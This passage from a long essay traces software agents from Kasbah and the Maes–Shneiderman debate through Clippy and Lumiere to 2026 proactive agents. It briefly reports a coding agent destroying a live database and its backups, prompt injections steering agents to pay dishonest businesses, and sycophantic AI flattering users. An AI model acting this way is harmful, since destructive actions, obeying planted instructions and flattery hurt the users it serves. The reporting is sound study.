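| Three quarters | $9.75 | $10.31 | $10.73 |
| All | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

Halfway through the selling period, the linear agent has cut its price by half of the $3 it can concede, the quadratic agent by a quarter and the cubic agent by an eighth. Kasbah named the curves after the seller's attitude, from "anxious" for the linear one to "greedy" for the cubic.

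Buyers' agents instead raised their bids over time. The seller's agent could answer a bid only with yes or no, and a yes was binding. Suppose a buyer's agent starts at $8 on the same day and rises in a straight line to $11 over the same two months. Its bid matches the linear seller's price after 40 days, at $10, and the cubic seller's after about 48 days, at $10.42. The cubic seller gets 42 cents more but has to wait another eight days, during which the buyer may find the CD elsewhere.

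Chavez and Maes kept the strategies this simple so that people could understand what their agents would do and trust them. But the simplicity also meant that an agent accepted the first bid that met its current asking price, even if a better one was about to arrive, which disappointed users in an early trial. In a larger trial in October 1996, about 200 people at the Media Lab traded real objects through their agents for six hours. The trial showed that people could use such a market, but they were guests at a one-day event, trading small items with allotted play money, so it provides little evidence of whether they would let an agent sell their car.

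IBM researchers wondered what would happen if such agents ran much of the economy. In the strategy+business profile, Jeff Kephart imagined sudden price wars lasting ten minutes or ten hours. His group wanted to find such problems in simulations before they arose in real markets.

### Language-model agents in the market

Microsoft researchers built a simulation of this kind for language models, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In their experiments, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home repair firms. A customer's agent might want certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them in ordinary language, and paid for one of the offers it received. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what each business charged, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

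The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only if the search tool gave them the right businesses. Results generally got worse as the agents saw more options. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Kasbah's agents took the first acceptable bid because a programmer had written that rule, but nobody had told the language models to favour the first offer. A real business that learned of this bias would invest in faster replies before better food.

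Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials, invented reviews or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but prompt injections led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses. These models are now well behind the best available, so the failure rates are out of date. The comparison still shows that, in the same market, the choice of model could determine whether a customer was cheated.

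Anthropic tested the effect of a better model with real people in Project Deal, which it described in 2026. It gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had its strongest model and others a smaller one. People with the stronger model got measurably better deals, but those with the smaller one did not seem to notice and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

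The participants were volunteers from one company, trading inexpensive things with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the stronger model for a higher price. But the result is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes agents will shift power to buyers, because a large retailer can afford a better negotiator than most of its customers. Instructions to agents, such as to bargain hard or be friendly, had no clear effect on prices. In Kasbah, by contrast, a seller who wanted to hold out for more could choose the cubic curve and calculate what her agent would ask on any day. Project Deal's participants could see only the deals their own agents had made, so they could not tell what a better agent would have got.

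## The 1997 debate over user control and responsibility

Pattie Maes debated Ben Shneiderman in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, where she used Kasbah as an example. They debated again that March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction. They came to agree on much of what a user should be able to see and control, but not on whether agents made it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake. That disagreement matters more now because agents built on language models do work in which mistakes cause more harm than those made by the agents Maes built.

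### Showing everything or handing it over

Shneiderman wanted interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, so that users would be willing to take responsibility for their actions. He thought a typical screen, with about 40 icons, made too little use of human vision, and he proposed showing 4,000 or more items at once.

Shneiderman's examples came from his own laboratory. FilmFinder plotted films as coloured points by year and popularity, and the user moved sliders to remove the ones that were too long or too old. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some of the points formed lines, which his group first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that police raids had brought in these offenders from the same county, on the same day, on the same drug charge. Shneiderman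 doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye would pick up in a tenth of a second.

Maes replied that such displays suited professionals with well-organised data. Her users might spend a couple of hours a week on the web, which was too unstructured and changed too often for anyone to plot. She also argued that people didn't want to do some tasks themselves. She would not repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for repairs, and someone choosing a film might prefer a suggestion to a set of sliders.

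Maes's position had softened by 1997. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, she said agents were the only solution to the complexity of the online world and that better interfaces would not be enough. In 1997 she called agents and better interfaces complementary, because users still needed a good interface for doing things themselves or bypassing the agent. She could imagine FilmFinder with an agent that highlighted the areas of the display its user would probably like.

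### What they agreed on

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on programs that adapt to their users. He accepted adaptation "below the table", where it did not affect what the user had to predict. For example, a car's engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture while the driver simply steps on the gas. He praised Firefly, Maes's website that recommended music and films by finding people with similar tastes, but said he couldn't find an agent on it, only choices to click. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible.

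Both also wanted users to see what an agent had recorded about them. Shneiderman quoted Maes's own principle, "Make the user model available to the user", and complained that most work on agents ignored it. A user who could see the model could delete a mistaken entry, such as a love of westerns that a film agent had inferred from her nephew's ratings on her account.

Keeping adjustments "below the table" helps less when an agent acts for its user. A driver can ignore the engine's adjustments because the pedal always does the same thing, but a mail agent that has learned something new may file the same kind of message differently next month. Its user needs to predict where the message will go.

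### Who is responsible?

Shneiderman objected mainly to the phrase "intelligent, autonomous agents," which he thought encouraged people to hold the computer responsible for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she did not think the problem was specific to agents.

In a 1995 prediction preserved by Elon University, Maes said people would question who was responsible if, for instance, an agent bought something its owner didn't want. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), a set of position statements for CHI 97, she wrote that people would cooperate with agents instead of exercising complete control and "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes". This is a reasonable description of delegation, but it leaves open who is responsible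 for the moves the user no longer controls.

A note that Shneiderman added to the transcript shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. During the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the debate, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share the rest. This supports Maes's point that ordinary products also raise the question of who is responsible. It also shows how delegation makes that question harder to answer, since none of the three had chosen to focus on the poster.

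Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks. He was right that the field had too few, but the criticism applied to him as well as to Maes. He had shown three demonstrations, and she had described her agents without reporting how well people did with them.

An audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes said she had deliberately worked on tasks where an error "is not very costly", such as recommending a web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman worried that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

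### Lanier: do people simplify themselves?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought agents were harmful even when their errors did little damage. He argues in *Agents of Alienation* that people defer to a program because someone has called it smart, and begin to think of it as a person and of themselves as something like a computer. They then limit themselves to the categories the program can handle. Agents take this further because they contain a model of the user, who starts to behave in ways that fit it.

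He pointed to owners of Apple's Newton, a pocket computer, who wrote notes such as "Call Mom!" that fitted neatly into its database. He also imagined an agent that notices an interest in Balinese ritual, files it under travel, and recommends a travel game show. If the user watches the show, the agent appears to have been right.

Lanier considered the reply that users could inspect and edit the agent's profile of them. He wrote that this would satisfy him, but that the program would no longer be an agent, because its user had taken responsibility for understanding it. This makes his criticism of agents nearly impossible to refute, since he wouldn't count any program that avoids it as an agent.

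Maes gave her best answer in a late-1990s interview with Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists. She accepted, adapting a remark of Marshall McLuhan's, that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. People had lost their skill at mental arithmetic because of pocket calculators, for example. She was happy to lose the habit of checking the fridge for milk, but not the habit of browsing the news. Her group had therefore built two versions of a newspaper agent. One selected articles for the reader, who might see an increasingly narrow range over time. The other left the newspaper complete and highlighted the articles it predicted the reader would want.

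The highlighting version answers much of Lanier's objection without requiring the reader to edit anything, but it works only if the whole newspaper is short enough to leaf through. A language-model agent that reads a hundred web pages and returns three paragraphs is closer to the version that selects, and highlighting those pages instead would not save its user much time.

Lanier also worried about the influence of money. In *My Problem with Agents*, he predicted that advertising agencies would turn into "counter-agent agencies", which would learn how agents worked in order to attract them. Something similar happened in Microsoft's simulated market, where some businesses tricked customers' agents into paying them.

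There is less evidence for Lanier's psychological claim that people would reduce themselves to fit a database. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, cites a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise, and they rated those answers as higher in quality. So a program can change how people judge themselves, but here it did so by flattering them, which is not what Lanier expected.

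### Feeling in control and being in control

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1994), Donald Norman expected people to accept agents if they felt in control, as they had gradually accepted automatic transmissions in cars. He thought an agent should take no expensive action without explicit permission, and its user should be able to trace and undo what it had done. He guessed that people would want full reports at first and later find them annoying, but would still want to be able to check them, as they do with bank records.

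Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build all this. He had seen a demonstration of an agent that arrived inside an email, asked permission to search the recipient's address book, and sent the results back. That agent was harmless, but he pointed out that another might ask permission for one thing and do something else.

Aiming for a feeling of control is a problem because users can feel in control when they aren't. A permission prompt may reassure someone who approves it without reading it, as many of Anthropic's paid testers apparently did.

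In *User Autonomy* (1996), the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum propose a more demanding standard. They define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons and goals. Their example is a colleague, Jim, who was delighted with his new video-conferencing equipment until his first call ended and he realised that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He taped on a card that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. Jim needed to know that nobody was watching, which a reassuring message on the screen could not have guaranteed.

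*Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) proposed judging agents by whether they protect the user's autonomy, as well as by competence, reliability and trust. An agent can undermine its user's autonomy by lacking a function she needs, being too complicated, hiding how it works or misrepresenting what it can do. The MIT mail agents were fairly open about how they worked because they explained a suggestion by pointing to similar past cases. But these explanations didn't state a rule, so the user couldn't easily check whether the agent was following her principles or had just found a coincidence.

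Defenders of agents can accept this standard, because it concerns the user's goals and doesn't require her to control every step. Someone who lets an agent handle her expense claims so she can finish a book has probably gained autonomy. The standard counts against an agent when the steps it takes over involve choices she cares about, such as which of two colleagues has to travel.

In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis drew on research about managers. A manager who delegates has to explain the task, decide how far to trust the other person, and check the work. Milewski and Lewis expected users of agents to face similar demands. Maes's learning agents were partly an answer to this, since an agent that watches its user needs few explanations, and getting to know it is worth the effort when it handles hundreds of messages. There is no such saving for a job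 that comes up only once. Language models have made tasks much easier to explain, but someone still has to check the result.

### When errors became expensive

Maes's choice of tasks was sensible, but it meant that her agents were never tested where mistakes could do serious harm, which is the test that matters most today. PocketOS lost a live database and its backups to a coding agent doing a routine job. The same general-purpose agent may recommend a web page and later spend money, so its developer can't rely on the task to limit the harm from errors.

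Experience with coding agents hasn't so far confirmed Shneiderman's worry about control rooms. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to let it run without asking for approval, so the bigger danger seems to be that people leave automation on when they should intervene. His remedy, thorough training for emergencies, still makes sense for pilots, but most people who approve an agent's commands have had no such training. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully.

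Shneiderman's view of natural language has held up less well. In 1997 he said that natural-language interaction had not been a success, and listed several products that had disappeared. Maes hardly disagreed, and used little natural language in her own agents. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026), the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen reports that a box for describing what you want is now the standard interface to AI. He still sees a role for pointing. He suggests using language to propose something large, such as a week in Kyoto, and pointing to correct a particular detail.

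Others now treat autonomy as something to set deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If an agent books travel, an approver would still confirm the purchase, while an observer could only watch the agent and stop it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building such agents, especially ones that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Coding agents already write and run their own code, so this proposal depends almost entirely on how well the constraints hold.

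### Does delegating weaken people's skills?

Maes accepted that someone who never repairs a car won't learn about cars, and thought this was fine as long as there was a mechanic to call. Several recent studies have measured what people lose when AI does part of their work.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out suspicious spots. But they were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those with AI, and the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without AI.

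Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. People who had the AI write everything tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious.

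The design of the assistant matters too. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with a standard chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A second chatbot, designed to give hints without revealing the answer, raised practice scores by 127% and did no clear harm to exam scores.

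People can also learn from AI help. Nielsen describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant, and by about 30% among the newest and least skilled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant was out of service, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. The assistant suggested replies that the workers could read and change, so they saw good examples all day, unlike someone who delegates an entire task to an agent.

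None of these studies followed people who had delegated whole jobs to an agent for years. Together they suggest that people lose a skill, or fail to gain it, when AI replaces their practice of it, and that this can begin within an hour or a few months. Maes's reply holds if the user will never need the skill. But a programmer who has to approve an agent's code must be able to read it, and delegating may be weakening that ability. The car owner is better off, because a garage that ruins her engine is usually held responsible.

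### Who answers for an agent in law?

In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (1999), Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School and Jacob Wobbrock, also at Stanford, asked who would be held responsible for a software agent's actions. They reported that people who blamed their computers had not succeeded in court, so "but my agent did it" was unlikely to work as a defence. They expected users to blame designers instead, and thought designers would be held responsible more often for more autonomous agents.

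The designer and the user could also share fault. Suppose an agent erases a disk and causes $10,000 of damage, and a court finds the designer 10% at fault for careless code and the user 90% at fault for ignoring a printed warning. In some American states, the user would recover $1,000. Other states allow recovery only if the user's share of the fault is below 50%, so he would recover nothing there.

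Recent law has mostly confirmed that a machine can't be held responsible. Jake Moffatt bought airline tickets after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. When he sought compensation, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

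The basic rule for purchases dates from a 1999 model law, adopted by 49 American states, which says that electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. So a user whose agent buys the wrong flight often has to rely on the airline's refund policy. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity similarly treated the user as the one who visits the online store.

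She may not recover much from the agent's developer either. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual customers outside Europe limited its liability to $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. On a $20 monthly plan, this comes to $240, however expensive the mistake. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and the destruction of data, but not data used for professional purposes. A family that lost its photographs might have a claim, while a law professor who lost his lecture notes probably would not.

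Shneiderman feared that talk of agents would let people escape responsibility. That has not happened in court, where a person or a company is still held responsible. But it is still hard to decide which one, and users often can't show what went wrong inside a system they don't control. Data & Society recommends that organisations using agents require an independent review and access to the records of an incident.

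### Maes and Shneiderman on today's agents

Maes is still optimistic about agents but worried about the people building them. In Rogers's early 2025 *Wired* article, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes called engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She said they were optimising agents technically but neglecting human design, that agents were still easy to trick, and that users trusted answers when they shouldn't. She thought this recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding. Agents have continued to attract money and attention since then, with no sign of such a collapse, but her complaint about misplaced trust fits the later studies of permission prompts and is close to what Shneiderman was telling her own field in 1997.

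Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent". In March 2026 he wrote that a computer is a tool, or a "supertool", and that only people have intentions. Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, agreed with this description of computers but thought it understated their effects. He argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users believe they know and obscure who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency.

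Shneiderman notes that most users don't know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles, and he proposes adding control panels to chatbots. A user would type a request in ordinary language, then see buttons and menus with possible goals, tones and formats. This would help someone who is unsure what to ask for, but it would do less for a user who gives an agent a two-hour job, because many choices come up only after she has left, and few of them could appear on a panel at the start. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. This would at last provide the kind of test Shneiderman asked for in 1997.

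## The Office Assistant: deciding when to interrupt

In January 1997, the month Maes and Shneiderman first debated, Microsoft shipped Office 97 with an agent called the Office Assistant. It was an animated character, by default a paperclip named Clippit, that answered questions and offered unsolicited tips. Most people called it Clippy, and many came to loathe it. The Assistant grew out of careful research on when a program should interrupt someone, but Microsoft left that part of the research out of the product.

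### How Lumiere guessed what a user needed

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) explains that they first wanted to know whether a human expert could advise people by watching them work. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from an expert in a soundproofed room, who watched a copy of the screen and typed suggestions without knowing what the tasks were.

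The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after being confused at first. Their bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then mistook this for a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice in the same wrong direction. With practice, they offered less advice, broke it into small steps and began it with "if you are trying to do x".

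The sessions also showed which clues the experts relied on. Someone who needed help might search through several menus, stop suddenly after a burst of activity, undo what she had just done, or close a dialog box as soon as it opened. None of these clues is conclusive, since a person might also pause to answer the phone. The researchers therefore built a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to the clues they tend to produce and gives each link a probability.

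Suppose 10% of users would welcome help at a given moment. Of those, 60% have just searched several menus and paused, compared with 10% of everyone else. When the program detects this pattern, the probability that the user wants help becomes:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

The pattern makes help four times as likely to be welcome, but the program would still be wrong more often than right if it offered help every time the pattern appeared. These numbers are invented; in Lumiere, experts supplied the probabilities. Clues also had to count for less as the user moved on, so an expert could give a clue, such as a menu search, a half-life measured in user actions.

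Excel did not report mouse, keyboard and menu events, so its developers built a special version that did. The researchers wrote a small language to turn these events into patterns with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The finished prototype covered about 40 problems people have with Excel and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions.

The program separately estimated which problem the user probably had and whether she would welcome help at that moment. If the second estimate passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with advice. In one demonstration, this happened after a user had searched several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused. The window did not move the cursor, and it had a "volume control", a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed by itself with the words "Sorry for the Bother",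 and the advice did not come back until the program's estimate of the likely problem changed.

### What reached Office 97

Horvitz and colleagues list the differences between their prototype and the product:

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40, in detail | Up to thousands per application, in less detail |
| User's skill | Stored profile, updated over time | Not considered |
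| User's actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, very recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Unrequested help | When the estimate passed the user's threshold | No use of the estimate |

The Bayesian part of the Office Assistant thus worked only when a user asked for help. According to Horvitz's account, *Lumiere Project*, the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules on top of the Bayesian system to make the character appear with unrequested tips. His group worried that this would distract people and hoped that later versions would use the probability estimate, and windows that users did not have to dismiss.

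Horvitz is defending his own design here, and neither account gives figures for how often users welcomed the prototype's unrequested help. But he and his colleagues published the list of omissions in 1998, when Microsoft was still promoting the Assistant and they still hoped to improve it, so the list is more than an excuse made afterwards.

### Reception and withdrawal

In 1997 Salon called the Assistant a step in a "decidedly Orwellian direction", because Microsoft boasted in its advertising that the Assistant monitored what people did. Horvitz played down its abilities, telling the magazine that it mostly guessed a question's topic from its keywords.

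The Assistant could work well when users asked it for help. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, someone who worked on the Assistant recalls helping a woman at a television taping who wanted to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. She typed the question in her own words, the Assistant pointed her to the mail merge feature, and she was amazed. This is a single anecdote from an insider.

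Most of the complaints were about the other kind. Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026) recalls how repeated lines such as "It looks like you're writing a letter" wore out people's patience. From 11 April 2001, Microsoft left the Assistant off by default. Years later Julie Larson-Green, a senior Office executive, said she had removed it and that it had been ahead of its time. Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* called this "complete nonsense" and accused the company of blaming its customers.

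### When acting beats waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed twelve general principles for combining agents with direct manipulation, which he thought researchers had separated too sharply. Under several of them, an agent should consider how uncertain it is about the user's goal, ask when the answer matters enough, make a mistaken offer easy to dismiss, and do less when it is unsure.

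His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's mail and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 500 messages that had led to scheduling and 500 that had not. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar with a draft appointment. If it couldn't identify the time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to her.

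To choose between acting and waiting, Horvitz assigned a utility, a value from 0 to 1, to each of four outcomes. Let A mean that the agent acts and G that the user has the goal in question, and let ¬ mean "not". If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utilities are:

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal. It becomes easier to read with two abbreviations. Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let c be the cost of acting when she doesn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Setting the two lines equal gives p* × b = (1 − p*) × c, and therefore:

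p* = c ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a client writes, "Lunch on Thursday?" An agent could open a draft appointment, which the user can close with a click. A bolder agent could write back and accept. These utilities are made up for illustration:

| Outcome | Open a draft | Accept by email |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts, user wanted it | 1 | 1 |
| Agent waits, user wanted it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent waits, user did not want it | 1 | 1 |
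| Agent acts, user did not want it | 0.9 | 0 |

Both actions save the user the same small amount of work, so b is 0.2 in both columns. The harm from an unwanted draft is 0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33. The harm from an unwanted acceptance is 1, which raises the threshold to 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. The agent should sometimes open the draft even when the user probably doesn't want it, but should accept the invitation only when it is fairly sure the user does.

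Asking is a third option. A question is a small nuisance whatever the answer, so give it a utility of 0.95 in both cases. Compared with waiting, it costs 0.05 if the user has no interest and gains 0.15 if she does, so it becomes worthwhile at 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. Acting without asking saves a further 0.05 when the agent is right. When it is wrong, the draft loses 0.05 compared with asking, and the email loses 0.95. The agent should therefore stop asking and act above these probabilities:

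- draft: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5
- email: 0.95 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.95

At a probability of 0.6, it would open the draft straight away but ask before replying to the client. These two cut-offs correspond to the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds of the MIT agents, except that they are calculated from how good or bad each outcome would be. LookOut's users could enter these values, called utilities, or set the two thresholds directly.

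The threshold depends on the situation. If the user is sharing her screen in a presentation, the penalty for an unwanted draft might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the threshold for opening one when the assistant can't ask first would rise from 0.33 to 0.71. If she is in a rush, waiting is worse when she does want help, so the threshold falls.

Horvitz also studied when LookOut should make its offer. People wanted time to read the message first, and more time for longer messages, up to a point. LookOut could learn each user's pace. The findings about timing came from a few users, however, and the paper doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut.

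Professor Mutlu's 2026 course in interaction design still teaches the method as the foundational framework for proactive systems. The method's weak point is its inputs. Few people could say whether to rate the annoyance of an interruption at 0.1 or 0.3, and the tenth unwanted offer of help with a letter is more annoying than the first. Horvitz's utilities can change with context, so a designer could include the effect of repetition, but an agent that treats each decision separately will interrupt too often.

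### Agents with faces

Microsoft had already tried using characters before the Assistant. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, replaced the Windows desktop with a cartoon house, where characters such as a dog named Rover guided the user. It sold badly, and Microsoft soon dropped it.

Bob drew on the work of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford. In a typical experiment by Nass's group, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who answered on a different one, as though they were being polite to it. They denied doing this. Nass and Reeves concluded that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In a comment on Hardcore Software, an engineer who worked on a voice assistant for General Magic recalls that people in Nass and Reeves's lab told him about the lab's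 work on the characters in Bob and Clippy.

The finding supports the use of cartoon characters less than it may seem to. The computers in the politeness experiment only displayed text, so people will treat a program socially whether or not it has a face. The finding also implies that people can find a program rude, just as they would a colleague who offered the same help with every letter and never noticed that they always refused.

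Shneiderman opposed all human-like agents. He argued that they deceive users about what a program can do, make the program harder to predict, and mislead designers into imitating a person instead of building a better tool. Horvitz had more sympathy for characters. In a 1995 video, *Demonstration of Lumiere*, he discussed using Lumiere's inferences to drive "social user interfaces". LookOut had an optional animated character that asked questions aloud and was meant to behave like a courteous butler. If the user said "not now" or closed the message, the character nodded and disappeared.

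Tests of on-screen faces in the 1990s gave mixed results. Janet Walker, Lee Sproull and R. Subramani (1994) gave people survey questions either as text or spoken by a face. People with the face took longer, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments. A stern face strengthened these effects, but people liked it less. Tomoko Koda and Pattie Maes (1996) gave poker-playing programs different faces. Players found faces likeable and engaging but had to pay them more attention. They judged a program's intelligence by how well it played. So a face attracts attention, which may help in a survey or game but is a drawback for an assistant that appears while someone is writing.

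Nass later tried changing the paperclip's behaviour while keeping its face. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010), he describes a version that asked whether its help had been useful. If the user said no, Clippy acted angry on the user's behalf and offered to send Microsoft a complaint. All 25 people who saw this version loved it. They saw it only in a short demonstration, and might have tired of the joke after a month of daily use. Still, their reaction suggests that people had no fixed dislike of the paperclip itself.

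### The proactive agents of 2026

For two decades after Clippy, few mainstream assistants started conversations with users. OpenAI moved back towards doing so in September 2025 with Pulse, in which ChatGPT researched topics unasked and presented the results as updates. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) compared Pulse to Clippy, which it said "got a bad rap for a reason".

Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, go much further. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working between conversations and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Meta's Muse, which came out a few weeks earlier, is also meant to act across a user's apps and services. Like the Office Assistant, a dot appears as a character, in this case a colourful, fuzzy creature that the user can name.

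In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery. She picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for her approval before placing it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another dot that finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves.

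A dot can therefore begin research by itself, but OpenAI says the dot uses read-only tools for this. Users can write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect the work in progress. They must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can pause the dot at any time. Dots were initially switched off in Enterprise workspaces, but since 18 November they have been available unless an administrator opts out.

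Read-only research limits the harm from a wrong guess, as Horvitz recommended, but the resulting message still takes the user's attention. Suppose an unwanted message takes $2 worth of it. The television refund is worth $300, so by his formula the dot should mention it if the chance she wants it is above 2 ÷ 302, or about 0.7%. If the dinner suggestion saves her $3 worth of effort, the dot should stay quiet unless that chance is above 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A single setting for how often a dot may interrupt would suit one of these cases badly.

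### When people welcome unrequested help

Language models are much better than Lumiere at working out what someone is doing, so recent studies give some idea of what is still difficult when an assistant can do this well. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested PEARL, an assistant that helped people play a game and commented on their moves. Four of the ten participants complained about its interruptions, the most consistent criticism in the study. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another said it gave feedback on every change, even before they had finished. The researchers call this the "Clippy failure mode". Participants rarely objected to the content of the comments, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it.

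*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses wearable sensors to decide when to offer help in daily life. The 20 people who tested it generally liked it, but 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant, so some of their goodwill may have come from its novelty. They wanted specific help they could act on, and disliked offers made just because a relevant object was nearby.

Both studies are small, but they fit a wider pattern. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reviews earlier work on proactive help from language models and concludes that timing matters as much as content.

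Even people find good timing hard to define. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) presents *PITCH*, a benchmark based on real group chats in which the participants themselves were asked when an AI's contribution would have been welcome. The benchmark accepts several right answers and treats lasting disagreement among participants as a fact about the group, not an error in the data. An agent in a group chat will therefore sometimes interrupt at a moment that suits one person and annoys another.

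Natural breaks are the safest times to interrupt. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) suggests using the short waits while an agent is working, when the user has little else to do. Another approach is to let the program choose the moment but let the user set how readily it interrupts. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports that many products now offer this setting, which is equivalent to Lumiere's volume control.

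### Inference, timing or character?

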